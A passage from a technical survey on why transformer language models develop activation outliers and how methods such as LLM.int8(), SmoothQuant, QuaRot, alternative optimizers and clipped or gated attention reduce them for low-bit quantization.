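| fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
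| fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

The models on either side of the jump come from different families, so they differ in much more than size. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, is from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model is one of Meta's fairseq models. The next smaller fairseq model has 2.7 billion parameters. The outliers in that family spread to every layer somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, but we can't tell from these data whether they did so suddenly.

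LLM.int8() also plots the spread of outliers against perplexity instead of model size, where it appears to follow a smooth exponential curve. The number of outlier features never falls as perplexity improves, but it does not consistently rise with size. For example, the 1.3-billion-parameter fairseq model has four, while the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 has two. The paper concludes that size is only one of several factors, along with the amount and quality of training data, and that the trend might be detectable in small models before any apparent jump.

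The evidence for a smooth trend is also somewhat weak. The curve has nine segments and is fitted to only ten models, so it would fit almost any data closely. GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter model differ by just half a point in perplexity, yet the share of affected positions rises from 28 to 75 percent. The 2.7-billion-parameter model has outliers at fewer positions than the less accurate 1.3-billion-parameter model.

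The harm from rounding also does not closely follow the supposed threshold. With vector-wise absmax scales, perplexity rose by 40 percent in the 125-million-parameter model, by 4 to 6 percent in the three middle sizes, and by 32 percent at 13 billion. It rose about as much in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which had outliers in every layer, as in the 1.3-billion-parameter one. OPT's benchmark accuracy does break down past 6.7 billion parameters, so the pattern is real in that family, but it is not a general rule about parameter counts.

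In his blog post, Dettmers described a more gradual process that ends abruptly. Even the smallest models have outliers, which start in the attention projections. Between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, some neighboring layers begin to have outliers in the same dimension. By 6 billion, about 60 percent of the layers share a dimension, and at 6.7 billion all of them do. He concluded that findings from models below 6.7 billion parameters should not be generalized to models above that size. This would have been a problem for most academic labs, which can't afford to train models that large. The conclusion also rests on the two model families he studied most closely, both from Meta.

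### The same architecture with different training

BLOOM was an early reason for doubt. It has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OPT-175B, yet it loses much less accuracy in 8 bits. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested whether training could explain such a difference. Working at the AI company Cohere, they trained one GPT-style architecture many times from scratch and changed only the training settings:

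- weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero at each step
- gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update
- dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training
- the 16-bit number format, either fp16 or bf16

Bf16 and fp16 are both 16-bit formats, but bf16 uses 8 bits for the exponent and fp16 uses 5, so bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes with less precision.

Training a 52-billion-parameter model took about 20 days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, so the team compared 6-billion-parameter models instead and stopped each training run at 75,000 steps. They then quantized weights and activations using vector-wise scales without decomposition, the method that had failed on large OPT models, and averaged the change in performance over eight language tasks.

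| 6-billion-parameter model | Change in average score in 8 bits |
|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1, no clipping | −0.09% |
| Weight decay 0.001, no clipping | −1.36% |
| Weight decay 0.001, with clipping | +0.41% |
| Weight decay 0.01, fp16 | −1.73% |
| Dropout 0.4 | −0.27% |
| Dropout 0.8 | −0.57% |

The model with a weight decay of 0.01 lost nothing from quantization when trained in bf16. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that strong weight decay, gradient clipping, no dropout and bf16 make a model easier to quantize. They used that recipe to train models of 410 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters to completion. At 52 billion, the average score went from 77.31 in 16 bits to 77.39 in 8 bits, although the paper's introduction gives a loss of about a quarter of a percent. OPT-66B, the nearest OPT model in size, lost about 42 percent on three of the tasks.

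With Dettmers's help, they also applied the outlier definition from *LLM.int8()* and found no outlier features in any of the 6-billion-parameter variants or the fully trained models. Following the original procedure, they lowered the magnitude threshold to 4.2, the level at which their smallest model had exactly one outlier feature. Most variants still had none, though the fp16 model with a weight decay of 0.01 had six. A threshold relative to each token's mean and standard deviation was no better for predicting losses from quantization. With it, they found 55 outlier dimensions in the finished 410-million-parameter model, which lost less than 1 percent in 8 bits.

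This is enough to reject the idea that every model past 6.7 billion parameters must have outlier features. The evidence on individual settings is weaker. The worst recipe lost 1.73 percent, far less than OPT-66B lost, so the team never reproduced the failure it was trying to explain. Differences of a few tenths of a percent between single training runs may well be noise, since one of the eight task scores moved by as much as three points in some comparisons. The team also found that losses grow with further training, but the comparisons stopped early.

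Number format is the best-supported cause. Rounding error at the input to one attention block was 6.9 times higher in the fp16 model than in the bf16 model, and OPT was trained in fp16 while BLOOM was trained in bf16. The same analysis provides evidence against LayerNorm gains as a general explanation. The gains varied about twice as much in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model, which suggests that they amplify outliers. But every gain is exactly 1.0 in the OPT model in the 6-billion-parameter class, and its rounding error was still 27.7 times that of Cohere's model.

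### Later tests at larger and smaller sizes

Ahmadian and colleagues left the architecture alone. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, changed it. They removed the normalization layers from each block, and to keep training stable they normalized the queries and keys and scaled down each block's update. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which needs no fixed threshold. If sⱼ is the root mean square value of dimension j over all tokens, then

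kurtosis = mean(sⱼ⁴) / (mean(sⱼ²))²

This measure is 1 when all dimensions are equally large and equals the number of dimensions when all but one are zero. For a table whose only row is (0.2, −0.5, 0.7, 60), it is almost exactly 4, the maximum, but it falls to 1.5 if the 60 is removed.

He and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, above the supposed cutoff. The ordinary pre-norm model had a kurtosis above 600, averaged over its layers. The altered model stayed below 10 and reached the same loss. Extreme outliers are therefore not necessary for good predictions at that size, at least in a fairly short training run of 6 billion tokens. They did not report 8-bit results for the 7-billion-parameter models.

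They did quantize models with 125 million parameters, using the same recipe as Bondarenko and colleagues. Quantization raised the ordinary pre-norm model's perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4, but raised the altered model's only from 15.64 to 16.01. Evidently, a model fifty times smaller than the cutoff can also perform badly in 8 bits.

Cohere advises training without dropout, but when He and colleagues turned it off, kurtosis rose in all three architectures they compared. In the ordinary architecture, kurtosis rose from 25.6 to 46.7 and 8-bit perplexity from 63.4 to 105.9. The perplexities varied a great deal with the text sample used to set the quantization range, but the rise in kurtosis was consistent. Cohere's advice may hold only in combination with its other settings.

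Training time also seems to matter. *S2D* (2026) compares three image encoders with the same architecture and size: CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Outliers were more severe in the models trained for longer, although the three also differ in their data and training objectives. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tracks massive activations, which occupy different dimensions from outlier features, through the training of the Pythia models. These activations grow along a regular curve whose shape is partly predictable from the architecture.

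The widest recent survey also concerns peak values rather than outlier features. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 models on the same 5,000 texts and recorded the largest activation anywhere in each model. A 27-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 3 family peaked at 696,320, more than ten times the largest number fp16 can represent, while one of the same size from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family peaked at about 1,850. Within a family, though, larger models usually had higher peaks. In Qwen2.5, the maximum rose from 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters to 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion.

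## Rescaling and rotating outliers, and the role of the optimizer

LLM.int8() adds computation time because it multiplies the outlier dimensions separately. Later methods rewrite the model so that it computes the same function with smaller outliers, and then round everything. SmoothQuant does this by rescaling individual dimensions, while QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate the whole hidden state. A rotated model can make exactly the same predictions without outlier dimensions, which raised the question of why training produces them.

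### Moving the difficulty into the weights

Per-column scales would preserve accuracy, but a chip can't apply them efficiently inside a sum. SmoothQuant does the division beforehand. It divides each activation column j by a factor sⱼ and multiplies the matching row of the weight matrix by the same factor, so the product doesn't change:

XW = (X · diag(s)⁻¹) (diag(s) · W)

The division usually costs nothing at run time, because the preceding normalization layer can absorb it into its gain and offset. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues ran 512 sentences through each model to find the largest activation in every dimension, and set the factors to

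sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

The exponent α controls how much of the outliers' scale moves from the activations into the weights. At α = 1, all activation columns have the same maximum, but the outliers move into the weights. At α = 0.5, each activation column and its corresponding weight row have the same maximum, √(max|Xⱼ| · max|Wⱼ|).

Suppose every weight row peaks at 0.6, ordinary activation columns also peak at 0.6, and one outlier column peaks at 60. The factor is 1 for the ordinary columns and 10 for the outlier. Dividing the outlier column by 10 lowers its peak to 6, and multiplying its weight row by 10 raises that row's peak to 6. The hundredfold gap in the activations shrinks to tenfold, and the weights, which had no gap, now have a tenfold one. An ordinary activation column now has about 26 effective levels instead of two or three.

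That is enough for 8 bits, even with a single fixed scale for the whole table:

| OPT-175B | Average accuracy, seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 66.9% | 10.99 |
| Plain W8A8 | 35.5% | 93,080 |
| LLM.int8() | 66.7% | 11.10 |
| SmoothQuant | 66.8% | 11.17 |

SmoothQuant also saves time. OPT-30B took 343 milliseconds to process four texts of 256 tokens in 16 bits, 388 with LLM.int8() and 228 with SmoothQuant. With SmoothQuant, a 530-billion-parameter model ran on 8 chips instead of 16, with the same average accuracy of 73.1 percent.

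The best α depends on the model. A value of 0.5 suited OPT and BLOOM, but GLM-130B, which has many outlier dimensions, needed 0.75. The method also relies on the weights having spare precision, which 4-bit weights lack because their largest integer is 7, compared with 127 for 8-bit weights. *DFRot* (2024) objects more generally that scaling moves outliers to the weights without eliminating them.

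### Spreading an outlier over every dimension

An orthogonal matrix R satisfies RRᵀ = I, so it can go between the activations and the weights without changing their product:

XW = (XR)(RᵀW)

Multiplying by R expresses a vector in new coordinates but preserves its length. The most useful choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d. Each new coordinate is then the sum of all the old ones, each multiplied by +1 or −1, divided by √d.

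With 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64, so a single value of 60 adds or subtracts 60/64, or about 0.94, in every new coordinate. If the other 4,095 values are typically around 0.5 in size, the rotation mixes them into new values of about the same size. The largest value in the row falls from 60 to a little under 3, and one 8-bit step falls from 0.47 to about 0.02.

QuIP and QuIP# had already used rotations to compress weights. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the hidden state itself, using a rotation matrix R. This works because RMSNorm divides a vector by its size, which a rotation doesn't change. RMSNorm's learned gains scale each coordinate separately, so QuaRot first moves them into the next weight matrix. It then multiplies every matrix that reads the hidden state by Rᵀ and every matrix that writes to it by R. It makes these changes once, before the model runs.

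Inside the blocks, nonlinear functions and position encodings prevent some rotations from being merged into the weights, so QuaRot applies those rotations while the model runs. For a vector with d dimensions, a fast algorithm needs about d · log₂ d operations for this instead of d². With 4,096 dimensions, that is roughly 49,000 operations instead of 17 million.

Ashkboos and colleagues quantized weights, activations and stored keys and values to 4 bits. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B rose from 5.47 to 6.10, compared with 83.12 under 4-bit SmoothQuant and 8.87 under QUIK, which kept 256 outlier features at higher precision. The 70B model's perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.79. In 8 bits, simple rounding after rotation gave the 7B model a perplexity of 5.50, almost the same as without quantization.

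The choice of rotation affects the quantized model's accuracy. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations on LLaMA2-7B at 4 bits, and the best scored 13 points above the worst on reasoning tasks. Scores with random Hadamard matrices still varied by 6 points. The team therefore trained the rotation on 800 text samples, leaving the original weights fixed, and reached an average score of 64.0, compared with 66.9 for the 16-bit model. Random rotations had already removed the outliers by the usual statistical measure, so that measure doesn't fully predict accuracy at 4 bits.

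By 2025 and 2026, new number formats had made rotation less important. Recent chips can multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers in small blocks that each have their own scale. In the NVFP4 format a block has 16 values, so an outlier reduces the precision of only the 15 other values in its block, while a rotation would spread it into every block. *FLAMIA* (2026) tested rotation on attention with outlier dimensions in the keys. Rotation lowered the similarity between the quantized and exact outputs from 0.937 to 0.857 in NVFP4, but raised it from 0.749 to 0.816 in MXFP4, whose scales are coarser.

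*Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found the same split in benchmark accuracy, with small differences in both directions. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes rotation as nearly neutral for running models in NVFP4 but still helpful in MXFP4. Some training recipes keep rotation for the gradients. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) found no measurable benefit from rotation in the forward pass of smaller models.

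### Why the outliers line up with coordinates

A rotated model computes the same function as the original but has no outlier dimensions, so the function can't explain why the large values are concentrated in single coordinates. Something in the architecture or training must favor the particular coordinates in which the model represents its activations.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated this at Anthropic in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), a year before QuaRot, and Liu and colleagues credit their work as an inspiration. Every block reads the hidden state through one full matrix and writes to it through another, so in principle training could represent a feature along any direction. A feature along a random direction would contribute only a little to each coordinate.

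They trained a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of them had at least one value above 6 somewhere in a test batch, a looser criterion than the definition of an outlier feature. They also computed the kurtosis of each token's vector x, where μ is the mean of its entries:

kurtosis(x) = mean((xⱼ − μ)⁴) / (mean((xⱼ − μ)²))²

This kurtosis is computed separately for each token, unlike the one He and colleagues used, and is about 3 for normally distributed values. Vectors made of randomly oriented features should score 3. The model's hidden states scored far higher, but after a random rotation the same vectors scored almost exactly 3.

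Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. LayerNorm treats coordinates individually, so they replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one gain for all dimensions. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme. Another possible cause was that limited floating-point precision makes it useful to keep large and small numbers in separate coordinates, but rotating a trained model's weights changed its loss by less than the difference between two random seeds.

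Next they inserted fixed random rotations during training. In one model, every block read from the hidden state through the same rotation and wrote back through its inverse. The hidden state had a kurtosis of about 3, but the coordinates in which the blocks computed had outliers much like an ordinary model's. In another model, every read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared from both the hidden state and the blocks' coordinates. Both models predicted text as well as the ordinary one. The outliers seem to arise when many layers share the same coordinates, and sharing them isn't necessary for good predictions.

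The strongest remaining suspect was Adam, the optimizer that most language models use. For every parameter θᵢ, Adam keeps a running average mᵢ of the gradient and a running average vᵢ of its square, and updates

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Suppose the first gradient for two parameters is (3, 4). Adam divides each entry by its own size, so its step is proportional to (1, 1). In rotated coordinates the same gradient could be (5, 0), and Adam would step along it, which is the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps along the gradient in both cases. According to the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, rotating a whole network's parameters before training and rotating them back afterwards doesn't change the model SGD produces, but it does change the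 one Adam produces.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured this effect in a matrix-fitting problem, where a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but left gradient descent's solution the same to within numerical error.

Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because they had ruled out other explanations but had not trained a model with another optimizer. Some evidence also suggests that Adam benefits from the standard coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers worse after a random rotation of the whole parameter space, which is a more drastic change than rotations between blocks.

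### Training with other optimizers

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. The models used one RMSNorm gain for all dimensions and a modified softmax, softmax-1, that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one. Models trained with SGD learn slowly, so the researchers trained these eight times longer than the others.

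| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp, which keeps only the average of squared gradients | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |

The paper introduces OrthoAdam, an optimizer that multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in those coordinates and rotates the step back. SGD with momentum eventually reached a better perplexity than Adam, so poor training alone does not explain the low kurtosis under SGD.

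Changing the optimizer was not enough by itself, though. When Kaul and colleagues combined OrthoAdam with ordinary LayerNorm, kurtosis went back up to 188.4, and with a separate RMSNorm gain for each dimension it was 380.9. This fits with the Anthropic result. With Adam, outliers can form without separate gains, but these gains also treat coordinates individually and can apparently produce outliers without Adam.

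With the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam's kurtosis was 323.0. A set of longer training runs shows which tokens are responsible:

| Change to a 130M model | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

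In GPT-2, OrthoAdam removed most of the outliers at tokens after the first but had little effect on those at the first token. Kurtosis at the first token corresponds roughly to massive activations, and kurtosis at the other tokens corresponds roughly to outlier features, although the team applied neither definition. They concluded that attention to the first token and the outliers across all tokens are unrelated problems. The Llama 2 results don't support this, since OrthoAdam had no effect on outliers at any token in that model until the team also changed the softmax.

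The two changes together also worked at 1.4 billion parameters. After 8-bit quantization with one absmax scale per tensor, including the outputs, perplexity was 13.45, compared with 45.05 for the ordinary model.

He et al. varied the optimizer as well as the architecture, again measuring outlier features by the kurtosis across dimensions. Lower learning rates reduced the kurtosis, as did a larger ε, which makes Adam's steps depend less on each parameter's own gradient history. In a 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cut the peak kurtosis from over 600 to below 10, but the model learned much more slowly.

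They also tried SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates like OrthoAdam but derives the rotation from the gradients. These are their 125-million-parameter pre-norm models, all trained with a high learning rate and no dropout:

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| AdamW with larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
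| SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |

Training with SOAP made an outlier-prone architecture usable in 8 bits and also improved its predictions. With SOAP and the altered architecture together, quantization raised perplexity by only 0.16 points. The larger ε reduced kurtosis but did not reduce the damage from rounding, though the 8-bit figures are again noisy.

Their measure can give the same result for a dimension with large values at every token and a dimension with one very large value. In a text of 1,024 tokens, a single value of 2,000 gives its dimension a root mean square of at least 62.5, as would a value of 62.5 at every token. The experiments therefore show that the optimizer affects how unequal the dimensions are, but not which kind of outlier makes them unequal.

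### Models trained with Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats a weight matrix as a whole. If the running average of the gradient is USVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and S diagonal, Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ. Rotating the gradient rotates this result in the same way, so Muon has no preferred coordinates. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers used Muon for GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, usually with AdamW for the embeddings and output layer.

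*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens with Muon, a single RMSNorm gain and an extra learned matrix after the embeddings. The model's activations had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. Quantized to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The recipe added only 2 percent overhead to training.

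This is the best evidence that outliers are avoidable over a long training run. But the recipe changes three things at once, so the main comparison doesn't isolate Muon's effect. Kurtosis again doesn't distinguish outlier features from massive activations.

Other comparisons are less direct. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that activations are much sparser in AdamW-trained models than in Muon-trained ones. This is consistent with fewer dimensions carrying more of the signal, but sparsity does not measure the number of outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared the two optimizers in distillation and fine-tuning. Muon-trained models had lower kurtosis per dimension on four benchmarks and lost less accuracy to 4-bit quantization on six of eight, so the two measures did not always match.

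### Alignment is not the same as size

The optimizer experiments mostly concern the coordinates in which a large vector appears. They say less about why the vector is large. An identity that He and colleagues derived helps to separate the two. For n tokens and d dimensions, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1,

n²d · kurtosis + Σ (i ≠ j) Fᵢⱼ² = Σ (a, b) Tₐᵦ²

Fᵢⱼ is the product of dimensions i and j summed over all tokens, and Tₐᵦ is the product of tokens a and b summed over all dimensions. The right side grows when the hidden states of different tokens resemble each other. Rotating the hidden state leaves the right side unchanged and only changes how the total is split between the two terms on the left. Similar tokens therefore allow high kurtosis, but the same similarity could instead appear as correlations between many dimensions without outliers. In a 1.2-billion-parameter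 model, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the same layer where the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8.

A large vector may also be useful to the model whether or not it is concentrated in one dimension. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers rescale the other features through normalization. RMSNorm divides by the vector's total size, so a large component spread over 4,096 dimensions would shrink the rest as much as one in a single dimension. On this view, Adam could cause outliers to align with individual dimensions, while the need for rescaling makes them large.

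Massive activations are harder to explain by the optimizer. Feed-forward blocks write them at a few particular tokens, and Adam's preference for certain coordinates doesn't explain why they would appear at the first token rather than the tenth. Adam's settings do affect their size. In the Llama-style models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained, raising AdamW's learning rate from 0.000075 to 0.0003 increased the largest activation from 1,447 to 3,818, but all of these models had massive activations.

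Even the alignment of massive activations with particular coordinates of the hidden state is not fully explained. In GPT-2 with OrthoAdam and a single RMSNorm gain, nothing obvious favors particular coordinates, so the first token's large vector should have been spread across them, with a kurtosis of about 3. Its kurtosis was 446.4, and fell to 10.1 only when Kaul and colleagues also changed the softmax. They do not report a model trained with SGD and the ordinary softmax, which would have shown whether the first token's outliers persist without any form of Adam.

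## Attention heads that learn to do nothing

The outliers at GPT-2's first token remained when Kaul and colleagues changed the optimizer, and shrank only when they also changed the softmax. Bondarenko and colleagues had already attributed outliers to the softmax in 2023, in *Quantizable Transformers*. Two years earlier they had worked around BERT's outliers by giving groups of dimensions their own scales, but now they asked why training produces outliers. They proposed that attention heads often need to leave the hidden state unchanged, which the softmax makes difficult, and that the outliers are a by-product. They then retrained models with attention that can produce a near-zero output more easily, and the outliers shrank sharply in most of them.

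### Where BERT's largest values occur

The team fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and recorded every value in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 more than six standard deviations from the mean. All were in seven of the 768 dimensions, mostly 180 and 720. The seven include 308 and 381, the two that Kovaleva and colleagues had set to zero in *BERT Busters*. More than 97 percent of the outliers occurred at separators, full stops and commas.

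*BERT Busters* had reported abnormal values in its outlier dimensions for up to 95 percent of token vectors. Both findings can be true, because six standard deviations is a high threshold. A dimension can have somewhat large values at every token and extreme values only at punctuation. The 2023 study is therefore mainly about extreme values at a few tokens, which resemble massive activations more than they resemble the outlier features of *LLM.int8()*.

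The attention patterns matched, with most tokens in head 3 giving nearly all their attention to separators and punctuation, whose value vectors were small. Suppose a token gives 98 percent of its attention to a separator whose value vector has length 0.1, and 2 percent to a word whose value vector has length 5. The head's output has a length of at most 0.2. Clark and colleagues had inferred such a no-op from attention weights and gradients, without measuring the value vectors. In other passages, the head updated the tokens that gave part of their attention to ordinary words and left the rest almost unchanged.

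A small vision transformer with 22 million parameters showed a similar pattern. It cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. More than 99 percent of its outliers fell in ten dimensions, and most were at uninformative patches, such as those in the background. A head in the next layer gave most of its attention to the same patches. On average across the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the outliers clustered near the borders, which usually show only background. The value vectors of these patches were smaller than those of other patches but not as close to zero as in BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues suggested that the model was too small, or trained too briefly, to learn a cleaner no-op.

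### Four steps from a no-op to an outlier

Their hypothesis links the no-op to the outliers in four steps:

1. To leave a token's hidden state unchanged, a head gives nearly all its attention to tokens that carry little information and have small value vectors.
2. The softmax brings the other tokens' weights close to zero only if their scores are far lower.
3. Normalization shrinks large values before the head reads them, so the previous layer's feed-forward block has to produce a very large value to create the necessary gap.
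4. No weight ever reaches exactly zero, so the gradient keeps pushing for a wider gap and the outliers grow for as long as training continues.

The gap in step 2 is easy to calculate. Suppose a token can attend to 128 tokens, and one of them, the sink, has a score g higher than the other 127, which are tied. The share of attention that misses the sink is

ε = 127 / (127 + e^g), which gives g = ln( 127 · (1 − ε) / ε )

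A head must have a gap of about 9.4 to put all but 1 percent of its attention on the sink, and about 14.1 to put all but 0.01 percent there. Each further tenfold reduction in the remaining attention widens the required gap by 2.3. Longer texts also require wider gaps, and with 2,048 tokens the gap that leaves 1 percent off the sink rises to 12.2. BERT-base divides the product of query and key by 8, so a gap of 9.4 means that the products differ by about 75.

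Step 3 depends on a normalized value growing very little once the raw value dominates its row. Suppose 767 numbers in a row of 768 have a magnitude of 1 and average zero. LayerNorm without its learned gain would turn a remaining value of 10 into 9.4, 60 into 25, and 700 into 27.7, which is almost the maximum possible. Raising the raw value from 60 to 700 therefore increases the value the head receives by only a tenth.

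This explains why a feed-forward block might produce very large activations, but it doesn't show that the block has to. A head could also widen the gap by enlarging its query and key matrices, without any change in the hidden state. The hypothesis doesn't explain why training would lead to larger activations rather than larger weights.

He et al. later provided some evidence on the role of normalization. Outlier features appeared in their models with LayerNorm, with RMSNorm and with a version that has no learned gain, in both pre-norm and post-norm layouts. The version without gains had the highest kurtosis. Outliers therefore don't require learned gains, and rescaling itself remains a plausible cause. Their models without the usual normalization layers had far smaller outliers, as step 3 predicts. But those models also normalized the queries and keys, which limits the score gap directly,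 so the experiment doesn't isolate step 3.

Step 4 is correct that the gradient never vanishes, but it does become very small. As the gap grows, the share of attention off the sink falls at a rate of ε(1 − ε), which is about 0.01 at a gap of 9.4 and 0.0001 at 14.1. With plain gradient descent, and nothing else acting on the scores, the gap would grow only with the logarithm of training time. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so it could keep taking substantial steps as the gradient shrinks. The softmax and the optimizer might therefore produce outliers together. Bondarenko and colleagues used AdamW for all their training from scratch, so their results can't test this.

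### Does dimension 180 belong to head 3?

The choice of head 3 rests on a doubtful argument. BERT-base has 12 heads that each work with 64 coordinates, and the team split the 768 dimensions of the hidden state into the same blocks of 64. This assigns dimensions 128 to 191, including 180, to head 3, and dimension 720 to head 12.

The hidden state is not divided this way. Each head's query, key and value matrices take all the dimensions as input, as the formulas in the appendix by He and colleagues show, and another matrix mixes the heads' outputs before the model adds them to the hidden state. Dimension 180 can therefore affect every head. BERT's seven outlier dimensions also happen to fall in seven different slices, so the rule links outliers to more than half of the heads regardless of what those heads do.

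A direct check would split each attention score into contributions from individual dimensions. If x is the value in dimension 180 at some token, q is the query, and w is the row of the head's key matrix that multiplies dimension 180, then that dimension contributes

x · (w · q) / 8

to the token's score. If this accounted for most of the gap in head 3 and little of it in other heads, the match would hold. The 2023 paper does not include this calculation.

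The outliers and the attention fall on the same tokens whichever head reads dimension 180, so the broader hypothesis doesn't depend on the match. Bondarenko and colleagues saw similar patterns in several heads, and which heads had them depended on the random starting weights. Puccetti and colleagues had also found that zeroing BERT's outlier dimensions could remove the vertical stripes from its attention, which suggests that some heads read those dimensions.

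### Clipped softmax and gated attention

If the outliers come from the difficulty of producing a near-zero update, then making such updates easy should prevent them. The team tried two changes to attention. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess:

clipped weight = clip( (ζ − γ) · a + γ, 0, 1 )

Here a is the ordinary softmax weight, γ is zero or slightly negative, and ζ is 1 or slightly more. With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. Scores of 4, 0 and 0, which ordinarily give weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, now give 0.96, 0 and 0. A clipped weight also passes back no gradient, so it no longer pushes the scores apart.

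The clipped weights no longer have to sum to one, which makes a no-op very easy in a long text. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.0078, which is below the cutoff. The head then outputs exactly zero without any gap between scores or a sink.

The second change, gated attention, leaves the softmax alone and multiplies a head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1:

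output = sigmoid( G(x) ) · ( a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ )

G is a small network that takes as input the hidden state x of the token the head is updating. Each head has its own G and computes a separate gate for every token. The simplest G is a single linear layer that takes 64 of the hidden state's dimensions, so the gates add only 780 parameters to each layer of BERT-base. Gating lengthened training by 3 to 8 percent, while clipped softmax added about 1 to 2 percent. Much larger models later used gated attention too.

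Like softmax, the sigmoid function never reaches exactly zero, but it needs a less extreme input to produce a small gate than softmax needs to produce a small weight. G has to output −4.6 for a gate of 0.01, regardless of the text's length, while softmax needed a gap of 9.4 for a similar reduction over 128 tokens.

Gates that started almost fully open gave results much like ordinary attention, including the outliers, while gates that started almost closed suppressed the outliers but reduced accuracy. Starting values between 0.25 and 0.9 worked for a six-layer BERT, and values between 0.1 and 0.5 worked for the vision transformer.

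### Retraining BERT with a softmax that reaches zero

The team trained BERT-base from scratch on books and Wikipedia in passages of 128 tokens, then quantized its weights and activations to 8 bits (W8A8). They repeated this with different values of γ, keeping ζ at 1. In the table, "largest activation" means the largest value in the attention layers' outputs, averaged over the validation set.

| γ | Perplexity | Largest activation | 8-bit perplexity |
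|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary softmax) | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| −0.005 | 4.44 | 407 | 75.3 |
| −0.01 | 4.35 | 198 | 7.06 |
| −0.015 | 4.37 | 39 | 4.54 |
| −0.025 | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| −0.04 | 4.51 | 19.8 | 4.65 |

Most of the improvement comes as the cutoff passes 0.0078, the average attention weight in a passage of this length. At γ = −0.005, a head that spreads its attention evenly still passes on about 36 percent of its usual output, but at −0.01 it outputs nothing. In experiments on passages of 32 to 256 tokens, γ worked best at minus two to minus four times the average weight. The outliers shrink when heads can easily output nothing, which is good evidence for the hypothesis.

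Raising ζ instead lets weights reach exactly one, which doesn't help a head produce an empty update. With ζ = 1.03 and γ = 0, the largest activation was 741 and 8-bit perplexity was 1,469, no better than with the ordinary softmax.

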